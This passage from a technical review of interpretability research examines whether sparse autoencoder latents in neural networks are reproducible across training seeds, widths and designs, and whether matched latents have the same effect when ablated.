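For seven days, this is 0.76 if $c = 0.5$ and 0.63 if $c = 0.3$. Under nearest-neighbour matching, the same kind of split would count as seven matches in the first case and none in the second.

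Common features probably survive changes of width better than the early work on splitting suggested. It is much less certain that a complete list of atoms exists. Peng and colleagues use the latents of their widest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, but at a quarter of that width, barely half the latents recurred when an SAE was trained with another seed.

### Width comparisons layer by layer

Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, trained a much smaller network, a six-layer model that writes molecules as strings of characters. They then trained ReLU SAEs of three widths on its residual stream at every layer. The table shows the share of the narrower SAE's latents that had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with at least one latent in the wider SAE, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.7.

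| Layer | 2,048 to 4,096 latents | 2,048 to 8,192 | 4,096 to 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% | 46.6% | 22.7% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 71.8% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 49.2% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 38.4% | 65.2% |
| 4 | 45.1% | 27.3% | 60.7% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 26.7% | 52.8% |

From layer 1 onwards, agreement falls with depth. The 55–65% recovery that Varadi and colleagues report for the deeper layers roughly fits only the last column. When width quadruples, the share falls to between 27% and 38%. The average best cosine in those layers is still 0.77 to 0.86, so many latents have a similar but not nearly identical counterpart. Varadi and colleagues suggest splitting as one explanation. They did not repeat any width with another seed, so some of the decline may be unrelated to width.

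Layer 0 does not fit the pattern, as the average best cosine between the two wider SAEs was only 0.41. If the 22.7% of latents that passed the test averaged at least 0.9, the others averaged at most 0.26, not far above the 0.17 expected by chance. One possible reason is that this early layer represents little beyond a small set of chemical symbols, so a wide SAE would have thousands more latents than are necessary to represent them.

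### What each SAE design can find

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every SAE design makes an assumption about how a network arranges its concepts, and finds the concepts that fit. Their argument rests on a latent's receptive field, the set of activation vectors on which it fires:

$$\mathcal{F}_k = \{x : z_k(x) > 0\}$$

In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts lie along the same direction at strengths 1, 2 and 3, such a latent can isolate the first or the third, but if it fires on the second it must also fire on one of the others. In a TopK SAE, a latent fires only if its score is among the $k$ highest, so its receptive field depends on the other latents and can take more varied shapes. However, every input activates the same number of latents, whether its concept needs two dimensions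 or fifty.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial data. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents perfectly detected a concept that a flat boundary could isolate (an F1 score of 1), but never scored above 0.5 on one that no flat boundary could isolate. TopK latents did only moderately well on both. In a second experiment, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a concept's variance only when $k$ exceeded its number of dimensions, while the other designs adapted the number of active latents to the concept.

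They also built SpaDE, which has neither limit and gives each latent a point in activation space. The closer an input is to that point, the more strongly the latent fires, and the activations for each input add up to 1. SpaDE detected both concepts in the first experiment perfectly. It also had the most specific latents on activations from the image model DINOv2.

These results show that designs can fail on different concepts, but they somewhat favour SpaDE because Hindupur and colleagues chose artificial data with the properties it handles. Their SAEs for DINOv2 had only 200 latents, and they studied only concepts that exclude one another. They didn't match latents between designs in these experiments, so we can't tell from them what share of a TopK dictionary would reappear in a ReLU dictionary trained on the same network.

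Direct comparisons of that kind seem to be rare. Most studies measure how well each design agrees with itself across seeds. This doesn't show whether different designs agree, because a design makes the same assumption in every run. Peng and colleagues kept the TopK design of their Gemini SAEs and varied only $k$. At 4,096 latents, 72.0% of directions matched between $k = 32$ and $k = 128$, compared with 87.0% between seeds. At 32,768 latents, the figures were 50.3% and 54.5%, so changing $k$ made little more difference than changing the seed.

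The choice of second design therefore matters for a cross-check. ReLU and JumpReLU latents both have flat boundaries, so a match between them is weaker evidence than a match between either one and a TopK SAE. SpaDE differs more, but comparing it with the others requires a different measure. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish methods that treat concepts as directions from methods that treat them as points. Two points in the same direction from the origin have a cosine similarity of 1, whatever their distances, even if they represent different concepts, so researchers would need to compare when the latents fire.

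## Whether matched latents have the same effect on the network

Researchers often ablate a latent to show that a network uses it. If the result reflects the network and not one SAE's training run, ablating the latent's match in another SAE should change the output in the same way. Li tested this on two image models. Depending on the setting, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs had nearly the same effect.

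### Why a shared direction is not enough

Ablating a latent subtracts its direction from the activation only where the latent fires, so ablating two latents with the same direction can affect different inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two such latents can have no inputs in common even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a concept always has the same direction but varies in strength. One latent could fire only when the strength is at most 2, and another only when it is above 2. Their decoder cosine similarity would be 1, but no input would activate both.

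*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in an experiment on artificial data. A good SAE had learned 22 latents for known features. Two of them had a cosine above 0.9999 with the true direction but never fired when their feature appeared alone, so ablating them had no effect.

The rest of the network can also treat two similar directions differently. Suppose a matrix $J$ describes how small changes at the SAE's layer alter the output, and $J$ is the same for every input. Suvorikova and colleagues show that for two latents with directions $d$ and $d'$,

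$$\text{similarity of effects} \approx \rho \cdot \cos(Jd,\, Jd')$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the two latents' activations across inputs. Take the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. If the later layers ignore the first coordinate, ablating the two latents has opposite effects. Perpendicular directions can likewise have identical effects. The formula holds only for small changes, and an ablation may be a large one.

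### Comparing two ablations at the output

A vision encoder such as DINOv2 cuts an image into patches and computes one activation vector per patch at each layer, much as a language model does for tokens. Li removed one latent's contribution from every vector at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded how the encoder's output changed. Li then did the same with the latent's match in an SAE trained from another seed, and calculated the output error:

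$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta^B_{\pi(i)} - \delta^A_i \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta^A_i \rVert^2}$$

Here $\delta^A_i$ is the change from ablating latent $i$ of the first SAE, $\delta^B_{\pi(i)}$ is the change from ablating its match, and the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes can be at most half the size of the first change. The error is 1 if the second ablation has no effect, and 0.25 if it has the same effect at half the size.

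Li trained five ReLU SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. Li then used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents one-to-one by decoder direction, pairing each sampled latent with one in each of the other four SAEs, for 2,560 pairs per setting. The seed also determined the order of the training data, so these runs were more independent than those in most seed comparisons. The table shows the results on 500 images not used to train the SAEs. The fourth column counts pairs whose decoder directions and encoder rows both have a cosine above 0.7.

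| Setting | Latents | Active per vector | Both cosines above 0.7 | Passed | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but many other pairs failed despite cosines that high. At DINOv2 layer 6, this happened for 208 of the 512 pairs (41%), compared with 21% for SigLIP and 11% in the last setting. A pair that counts as a shared feature under the usual threshold may therefore have clearly different effects on the network.

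The settings rank in the same order with a pass mark of 0.1 or 0.5 as with 0.25. The shares are 7.5%, 34% and 61% at 0.1, and 16%, 46% and 75% at 0.5.

Li had developed the test on a fourth setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 latents, where 41% of pairs passed. Compared with that setting, halving the width raised the share to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. The drop may be due to low sparsity rather than the layer itself. The SAEs at layer 6 used 552 latents at once to describe vectors with 768 dimensions, and SAEs on language models also agree less when more latents fire.

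The passes were concentrated in a small group of latents. At DINOv2 layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled latents passed in all four other SAEs. If every latent had the same independent 12% chance of passing in each SAE, fewer than one would be expected to pass in all four.

Splitting explains few of the failures. Li replaced the matched latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE, fitted to reproduce the first latent's contribution. This raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 at DINOv2 layer 6, and by about 50 or 60 in the other settings. But the weights were the same for every input, and two sets of latents can span the same plane even if no fixed weights turn one set's contributions into the other's. The second SAE might therefore still represent the same information in a different way.

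### What the controls rule out

Li ran the same test on pairs of latents that should fail it, because passing would be little evidence of a match if almost any two latents could pass.

| Control | What changes | Pairs per setting | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The second SAE's decoder directions stay at their random starting values while its encoder learns | 3,200 | 0 in all three settings |
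| Surrogate data | The second SAE trains on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations | 2,560 | 0 for SigLIP, 1 for DINOv2 layer 11 |
| Shuffled matches | Both SAEs are normal, but each latent gets another latent's match | 1,536 | 0 in all three settings |

The random-direction control is weak. A random direction in 768 dimensions rarely has a cosine above 0.2 with any latent in a dictionary of this size, so the two ablations subtract almost unrelated vectors. Surrogate data provide a stricter control because an SAE trained on them can still learn the directions along which real activations vary most, even though the data contain no images. Li did not train surrogate SAEs for DINOv2 layer 6.

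Shuffling the matches tests whether latents from two normal SAEs tend to have similar effects regardless of how researchers pair them, and they do not. When the same latents kept their correct matches, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 pairs passed in the three settings. Giving each latent its second-best match would be a stricter control, because a randomly chosen latent usually fires on quite different parts of an image.

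As expected, all 640 sampled latents in each setting passed against Li's reordered and rescaled copy of each SAE, and none passed against the copy with reassigned encoder rows.

### A cheaper test at the layer itself

Running the later layers for every pair is slow, so Li also used the earlier formula for the difference between what two latents add at the SAE's own layer. Its derivation starts from the latents' activations $z_t$ and $z'_t$ on vector $t$ and their decoder directions $d$ and $d'$, both of length one. The squared difference between their contributions expands to

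$$\sum_t \lVert z_t d - z'_t d' \rVert^2 = \sum_t z_t^2 + \sum_t z_t'^2 - 2c \sum_t z_t z'_t$$

where $c = d \cdot d'$ is the decoder cosine. Dividing by $\sum_t z_t^2$, the squared size of the first latent's contribution, gives the layer error:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t z_t'^2}{\sum_t z_t^2}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sum_t z_t z'_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t z_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t z_t'^2}}$$

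Here $r$ is the relative strength of the two latents' activations, and $\rho$ is their activation cosine (written $a$ earlier).

A pair of latents can fail even when the cosines $c$ and $\rho$ are both fairly high, because the formula multiplies them. When the latents are equally strong ($r = 1$) and both cosines are 0.9, the layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38, which is above 0.25, so the pair fails. If both cosines are 0.96, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.92 = 0.16 and the pair passes.

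For given cosines, the error is lowest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if both latents fire in perfect proportion. The error can be below 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is above about 0.87.

With the same cutoff of 0.25, predictions based on the layer error were wrong about the output test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on weights alone, which required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, was wrong for 57 to 86 pairs. Li chose these thresholds because they best predicted the results in the development setting. The rule is much stricter than the usual threshold, since a decoder cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of only about 16 degrees.

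Computing the layer error took about 0.01 seconds per pair at DINOv2 layer 6, and the output test took 1.08 seconds. But the faster test can miss a real difference. Li used 250 new images to retest eight pairs on which the two tests had repeatedly disagreed. The tests still clearly disagreed on one pair from DINOv2 layer 11, which had a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45. The two latents add similar vectors, but the last layer of the encoder magnifies the difference between them, which is the problem that the matrix $J$ describes.

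### Planned and post hoc results

Before measuring the three settings, Li fixed the 0.25 pass mark, the random-direction and surrogate controls, the rule based on weights, and three comparisons. In the first comparison, the share of matched pairs that passed had to exceed the share of control pairs that passed by more than 10 percentage points. It did in all three settings, but only narrowly at DINOv2 layer 6, where the 95% interval for the 12% share extends down to 9.6%.

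In the second comparison, Li checked whether the output test provides information that the weights don't. Li split the test images in half and checked whether the results on the two halves agreed with each other more often than the weight-based predictions agreed with either half. The difference reached the required margin in only one setting, by a single pair, and in no setting on a fresh set of images. So for most pairs, a researcher who applies strict enough thresholds to the weights learns nearly as much as from running the later layers.

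The third comparison, whether latents that pass also keep their meaning, was impossible. Li tried to name each latent after the kind of object it fired on, but more than nine in ten had no clear name. Two latents could have the same effect on the network for these images and still need different descriptions.

Li added the layer error, the shuffled matches and the alternative pass marks after seeing the results of the planned comparisons. The layer error's advantage is still fairly convincing, because it held up on new images and on a second sample of latents from the same SAEs.

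The percentages may not carry over to other SAEs, because all of Li's SAEs used the same ReLU recipe and trained on only 4,000 images. For DINOv2, those images gave about a million vectors, and training used each one roughly 80 times. More varied data might raise the pass rates, since SAEs on language models agree more after training on more text. The results also cover only ablation. Differences in when two latents fire should matter less in steering, because researchers choose where to add a direction.

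### Evidence from language models

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) provides the closest comparison on language models. Researchers commonly measure an ablation's effect at the token where the latent fires most strongly, and that token depends on the SAE. Noël matched latents across six Gemma Scope SAEs by decoder direction. Matched latents peaked at the same token in 30–48% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs, and even near-duplicates did so only 60% of the time. The six SAEs also differed in width and sparsity, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the seed.

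Noël then trained six TopK SAEs from identical starting weights, changing one training choice in each, such as the learning rate or the order of the data. Because the SAEs started from the same weights, Noël could compare latents at the same position without matching them. Noël ablated each latent at selected tokens and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. The table shows how much of the variance came from particular latents having different effects in different SAEs.

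| Where Noël measured the effect | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| At each SAE's own strongest tokens | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| At the same tokens for every SAE | 0.0% | 2.4% |

Another way of choosing the shared tokens gave 0.0% and 6.3%. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from measuring at different tokens.

This is compatible with Li's low pass rates. Noël compares effects only on shared tokens, where the latent fires in all six SAEs, so the comparison leaves out differences in when latents fire, which Li's test counts as errors. It also excludes latents with no shared tokens, 45% of those tested on Gemma 2 and 65% on Gemma 3. It compares only the size of each effect, and two ablations can change a prediction by the same amount in different ways.

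SAEs trained with different recipes may disagree more. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) matched latents by the word they represent instead of by direction. On two Gemma models, they compared 627 pairs, each with one latent from Gemma Scope and one from a set of BatchTopK SAEs. Ablating the BatchTopK latent tended to disrupt later layers more. The SAEs differed in several respects, so the result doesn't show which part of the recipe was responsible.

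Groups of latents may have more repeatable effects than single ones. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares SAEs trained from four seeds on a physics model that also predicts its own error. Removing one latent raised the predicted error by 0.19 to 0.61, depending on the seed. Removing a whole family of latents raised it by 0.78 to 1.01, a much narrower range in relative terms. In one seed, two latents shared a role that a single latent had in the others, and the expected response returned only when the researchers adjusted both.

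*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers selected a group of latents for each combination of task and SAE design, then ablated that group in a language model. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations, and by more than when they ablated random groups that were equally active. Each design therefore contained latents that mattered for the task, but the experiment did not test whether groups from different designs changed the model's output in the same way.

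## When dictionaries agree for the wrong reason

Matched latents from two SAEs can share a direction, fire on the same inputs and have the same effect on the network, and still mislead researchers in the same way. Agreement between two SAEs is evidence only to the extent that they are unlikely to be wrong together. Biologists met this problem when several fluorescent tags produced the same false clusters in bacteria. Two SAEs can share a fault because researchers started them from the same weights, or trained them on the same text with the same loss.

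### Why independence matters

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave a well-known version of the argument in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Biologists had seen small dark spots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets under an electron microscope and wondered whether the instrument had created them. The same spots then appeared in the same places under a fluorescence microscope. One instrument forms its image from electrons and the other from light that dyes give off, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false pattern. Agreement between two electron microscopes of the same model would have been much weaker evidence.

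Hacking also discussed tiny metal grids with a letter in each square. Technicians draw the grid at a readable size and shrink it photographically until the letters are visible only under a microscope. When the microscope shows the letters, people trust the image because they know what is on the grid. Researchers have a similar reason to trust an SAE that recovers known features from artificial data, provided that real activations resemble that data.

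In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust if several independent methods lead to it, and warned that methods can seem independent when they are not. His example was a set of mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups of organisms. The models all predicted that group selection would rarely matter. But the biologist Michael Wade found that they shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak, and in his experiments with flour beetles it had strong effects.

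### Stable and wrong

The seed problem has a close parallel in clustering, which sorts data points into groups. One common way to choose the number of groups is to run the algorithm on several samples and keep the number that gives the most consistent result. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) studies algorithms that look for the grouping that minimizes an objective function. It proves that, with enough data, the result is stable if only one grouping reaches the minimum, even if the number of groups is wrong. The result is unstable when symmetry makes several groupings tie for the minimum.

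Suppose the data form three equal groups, at 0, 4 and 10 on a line, and a researcher sorts them into two groups by minimising the total squared distance from each point to the centre of its group. With one point in each place, merging 0 with 4 gives a total of 2² + 2² = 8, and merging 4 with 10 gives 3² + 3² = 18, so every large sample will merge 0 with 4. If the middle group is at 5 instead, both mergers give 12.5, and the answer changes from sample to sample. The data have three groups in both cases, so the two-group answer is wrong even when it is the same in every sample.

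An SAE's loss can favour a wrong answer just as consistently. In absorption, for example, the sparsity penalty favours a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short". If training always reached the lowest loss, every seed could produce a latent with the same gap. Real training often stops short of the lowest loss, so the clustering theorem does not apply directly. But better training would only remove differences between seeds, not errors that lower the loss.

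### How much a second dictionary adds

Suppose that a real feature has a latent in any given dictionary with probability 0.75, and that an artefact of training has one with probability 0.05. If the runs are independent, the chance of finding a latent in both dictionaries is 0.75² = 0.5625 for the real feature and 0.05² = 0.0025 for the artefact, so a match favours a real feature by 225 to 1. Faults shared between the runs quickly weaken this evidence.

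Now suppose that the artefact's appearances in the two runs have a correlation of $\rho$. For an event with probability $p$ in each run, the chance that it happens in both is

$$P(\text{both}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is 0.0025 + 0.02375 = 0.02625, and the odds fall to about 21 to 1. Most of that comes from the first dictionary, since a single hit already gives odds of 0.75 / 0.05 = 15 to 1 in favour of "real". The last column of the table shows the factor by which the second hit multiplies those odds.

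| Correlation between artefacts | Artefact's chance of a second hit after a first | Odds for "real" after two hits | Factor from the second hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 225 to 1 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 78 to 1 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 21 to 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 11 to 1 | 0.75 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second dictionary adds very little evidence. At a correlation of 1, finding the feature again is slight evidence that it is not real, because an artefact always reappears, whereas the second dictionary sometimes misses a real feature.

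More runs of the same kind do not solve the problem. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because, half the time, a shared cause determines whether the artefact appears in all runs or in none. Three hits out of three then give odds of about 17 to 1, lower than for two out of two, whereas independent runs would give 3,375 to 1. The 95 further runs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained measure a feature's reappearance rate precisely, but they cannot reveal a fault shared by all 96.

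The calculation assumes that every latent is either real or an artefact, that real features appear independently and with the same probability, and that the matching rule is always correct. The two probabilities are only illustrations. In the GPT-2 study, 0.75 was the average reappearance rate and 0.05 was the cutoff for calling a feature unstable, but nobody knows which of those features are real.

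Researchers also have to combine the odds with how plausible the feature was beforehand. A researcher who picks a latent from the first dictionary has already used the first hit, so only the second dictionary's factor is new. If half of such latents are artefacts, a match in an independent dictionary raises the chance that the latent is real from 50% to 94%. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 59%. A missing match is weaker evidence than a match even when the runs are independent, since it favours "artefact" by 0.95 / 0.25, or about 4 to 1.

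### The case of archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed a design that seemed to remove most of the disagreement between seeds. In an ordinary SAE, training can move a decoder direction anywhere in activation space. An archetypal SAE builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to summarise the data as 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version of the design also allows a small departure from the average:

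$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $D$ is a latent's direction and each row of $C$ is a cluster centre. The weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and no row of $\Lambda$ may be longer than a fixed limit $\delta$. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but not $C$.

Fel and colleagues compared four runs of each SAE design on the image model DINOv2, changing only the seed. With 2,000 latents, the mean matched cosine was 0.927 for relaxed archetypal SAEs, 0.710 for ReLU SAEs and 0.542 for TopK SAEs. The archetypal SAE explained 89.3% of the variance and the TopK SAE 89.5%, so the extra agreement seemed to come with almost no loss of explained variance.

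Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace the agreement to the starting weights. In the published code, $W$ starts as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each latent's decoder direction starts as one of the cluster centres. Runs that use the same centres therefore have identical decoder directions before training. Their encoder weights and data order can still differ, but the stability score compares only decoder directions. The TopK SAEs did not start with this agreement because their decoders were initialised with different random values.

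Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability from stabilisation. Two runs are stable if their dictionaries agree at the end of training. They stabilise if their dictionaries start out different and move closer together during training. Stabilisation is better evidence because something other than the starting weights must have brought the dictionaries together. Researchers can test for it by measuring the distance between the two dictionaries throughout training.

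They did this for SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 6 of Pythia 160M, using one minus the mean maximum cosine as the distance. Two archetypal SAEs with the same initialization stayed at a distance of about zero for all 50 million tokens. Two TopK SAEs with different random initializations began far apart and ended at a distance of about 0.17. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal SAEs different random values of $W$ and $\Lambda$, the distance fell from 0.88 to about 0.35, which is about twice the final distance between the TopK SAEs.

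In another experiment, they separated the effect of the archetypal constraint from that of the shared start. They used Fel and colleagues' published example notebook, which trains on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, and repeated the experiment on Pythia. The table gives the mean matched cosine between two runs, which is one minus the distance they report.

| Design and start | Rabbits: agreement | Rabbits: explained variance | Pythia: agreement | Pythia: explained variance |
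|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 0.573 | 0.80 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 0.542 | 0.83 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal with the constraint removed, shared start | 0.93 | 0.570 | 0.89 | 0.914 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.93 | 0.570 | 0.89 | 0.914 |

An ordinary TopK SAE that started from the cluster centres agreed with its repeat more closely than the archetypal SAE agreed with its own. High agreement therefore doesn't require the constraint, which reduced both agreement and reconstruction quality in these experiments. Brzozowski and Chung point out that removing the constraint turns the archetypal SAE into a TopK SAE with the same start, so the last two rows are identical and count as one result.

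The experiments give strong evidence that a shared start can produce this kind of agreement, but they are less conclusive about whether the constraint helps when the starts differ. Only the Pythia experiment tested different starts, and it used 4,096 cluster centres where Fel and colleagues had used 32,000, so the directions had less room to move. A random average of thousands of centres also lies close to their overall mean, which is probably a poor place to start. A fairer test would compute new cluster centres for each run from a different sample of the data. Brzozowski and Chung did not try other settings, and acknowledge that the constraint might help under some of them or after longer training.

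Fel and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the critique as of December 2026. They also have evidence for archetypal SAEs that does not depend on stability. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, and tested whether each object had its own latent. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs averaged 95% accuracy and TopK SAEs 81%. The critique did not repeat this test, so it is unknown whether a TopK SAE that started from the cluster centres would do as well.

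Starting every run from the same cluster centres can still be sensible. It gives different laboratories similar dictionaries, so they don't have to explain a new set of latents each time. But the resulting agreement is weak evidence about the network, because the researchers built much of it in before training.

### Cosines measured from the wrong origin

The same critique describes another way to overstate agreement. A cosine compares directions from the origin, but a network's activations often lie around a mean vector $\mu$ some distance away. Vectors from the origin to different parts of this cloud all share the component $\mu$, so they look alike even if they differ in every other respect. Brzozowski and Chung compare the effect to a distant galaxy, whose stars all appear in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are.

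If every vector is $\mu$ plus a departure of the same length, perpendicular to $\mu$, the cosine measured from the origin is

$$m + (1-m)\,c, \qquad m = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2}$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the departures and $\lVert u \rVert$ is their length. Unrelated departures have $c = 0$, so their vectors appear to have a similarity of $m$. Brzozowski and Chung measured an average cosine of 0.362 between cluster centres in Pythia and 0.298 in DINOv2. After they subtracted the mean activation, both averages were almost exactly zero.

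At $m = 0.362$, two vectors reach the usual threshold of 0.7 when their departures from $\mu$ have a cosine of only 0.53. If $\mu$ is about one and a half times as long as the departures, even unrelated vectors pass the threshold. The distortion is small for close matches, raising a true cosine of 0.9 to 0.94 at $m = 0.362$. It mainly makes poor matches look moderate, which matters most when averaging over a whole dictionary.

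Archetypal SAEs are especially vulnerable because they build their directions from activations. Ordinary SAEs should be less affected, since they first subtract a learned centre and their directions mostly describe departures from it. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the data, which would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. Their audit shows that the notebook's scores lack the correction, but not how Fel and colleagues computed the published ones. The argument about shared starts doesn't depend on this, because Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean in their own comparisons.

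### One seed for a whole collection

A shared start is harder to notice when researchers download SAEs that someone else trained. The SAEs in the Gemma Scope collection, for example, all started from one seed. To set the starting weights, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) drew random decoder directions, scaled each to length one, and copied them into the encoder. With a single seed, two SAEs of the same size would normally start with identical weights, even at different layers.

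Paulo and Belrose raised the shared seed as a problem for *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024), which used the collection to follow features from layer to layer in Gemma 2 2B. Balagansky and colleagues matched the latents of neighbouring layers one-to-one by their weights, then used a language model to compare the descriptions of each pair. From about the tenth layer on, many pairs had the same meaning, and the similarity remained noticeable for about five layers.

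The shared seed can't fully explain these matches. When Balagansky and colleagues paired latents by position instead of matching them, the error was high, so the latents had not generally kept their starting positions. In the earliest layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning, although those SAEs shared the seed too. Neighbouring layers should also share some features, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. To measure how much the seed contributed, someone would have to retrain the SAEs from different seeds and repeat the matching.

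Matching the features of two equally wide dictionaries one-to-one can quickly reveal a shared initialization, if training has not erased it. If the dictionaries were initialized independently, on average about one matched pair will have the same position in both dictionaries, whatever their width. Hundreds of such pairs would be strong evidence of a shared initialization.

The successor collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), provides SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. It allows a proper comparison only at four layers of each model, where it includes extra seeds for one combination of width and sparsity. The SAEs for the chat versions were trained starting from the finished SAEs for the base versions, so a latent that appears in both may have been carried over from the base SAE.

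The same question arises for their crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several layers at once. These also started from trained single-layer SAEs, and their decoder directions were still fairly similar after training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer features were good approximations to what the crosscoder needed. But training might not have moved the directions far even if they were poor approximations. A crosscoder that reached the same features from random weights would be much better evidence.

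### What separate runs still share

Some seed comparisons change more than just the starting weights. Li also changed the order of the training data, and Braun and colleagues changed which text samples the SAE trained on. Even these comparisons leave several conditions unchanged, any of which could put the same error into both dictionaries.

| Shared condition | Error that both dictionaries could contain | Change that could expose it |
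|---|---|---|
| Training text | One latent for two features that always occur together in that text | Train on text in which the features occur separately |
| Layer | A latent that captures only part of a feature spread over several layers | Compare other layers, or a crosscoder trained from random weights |
| Reconstruction loss | Latents for large variations in the activations that the network hardly uses | Train an SAE to preserve the network's output |
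| Sparsity assumption | General latents with gaps, or one latent for a combination such as "blue square" | Allow more active latents, change the design, or use a method without an SAE |
| Explainer model | The same wrong description for both latents | Use an unrelated explainer, human readers, or inputs written to test the description |

An error caused by the training text can appear in every seed. Suppose that all the French in the training text is legal French, and that the network represents "French" and "legal" by perpendicular directions $f$ and $l$ of length one. The activation on French text is then always $f + l$, so every run can use one latent instead of two by learning the direction $(f + l)/\sqrt{2}$. Before any bias, the latent's score is 1.41 on a French contract and 0.71 on a French recipe. Researchers who test it only on text like the training text may call it a French latent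 in both dictionaries, and the second dictionary will seem to confirm the first. Testing it on French recipes and English contracts would reveal the mixture, because the latent responds equally to both.

The random-network control of Gerasimov and colleagues rules out the simplest form of this worry, that shared text and data order alone make features recur. The error in the French example is still possible because it depends on what the network has learned as well as on the text.

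Changing the loss is a useful test only if the second SAE does not start with the first one's latents. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs from the start to preserve the network's output. McDougall and colleagues instead took a few trained SAEs and briefly fine-tuned them on a mix of that objective and ordinary reconstruction. This takes much less compute, but a latent that survives brief fine-tuning has passed a weaker test than one that reappears in an SAE trained from scratch.

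The explainer model can create agreement after the SAEs are trained. Paulo and Belrose used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct both to write the explanations and to test them. If that model tends to describe patterns too broadly and then interprets its descriptions just as broadly, latents from any number of SAEs could receive the same inflated score. Balagansky and colleagues first compared descriptions with GPT-4o, then switched to the smaller GPT-4o mini because the results were similar. That similarity justifies using the cheaper model, but it is weak evidence that either model's judgments were correct, because both come from one company and may share biases. A model from another developer would be a better check, and human readers would be better still.

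Changing more conditions at once makes shared errors less likely, but it also makes real features harder to match. Suppose that changing the second SAE's design and training text, rather than only its seed, lowers the correlation between artefacts from 0.5 to 0.1 and a real feature's chance of reappearing from 0.75 to 0.5. If an artefact's chance of reappearing is then 0.145, a match multiplies the odds that the feature is real by 0.5 / 0.145, or about 3.4, compared with 1.4 when only the seed changes. Finding no match is weak evidence of an artefact, since it multiplies those odds by only about 1.7.

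## Which claims survive a requirement of agreement

Whether a claim survives a cross-check depends on the kind of claim. One good match in an independent dictionary supports the claim that a network has a feature for legal prose. But agreement among dictionaries can't show that a network has no feature for deception, however many are compared, because they may all miss it. The table sorts seven common claims by the agreement they need.

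| Claim | Agreement it needs | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| A feature exists | A match in direction and firing in at least one independent dictionary, plus a test of the description | Often survives |
| A feature is absent | More than dictionaries can provide | Rarely supported |
| The list of features is complete | Further dictionaries add nothing new | Fails |
| This latent is a basic unit | The same latent, undivided, at other widths and in other designs | Usually fails |
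| A region of activation space carries some information | Groups of latents that span similar subspaces | Usually survives |
| Removing a feature has a given effect | Ablating the match changes the output in the same way | Survives for some latents |
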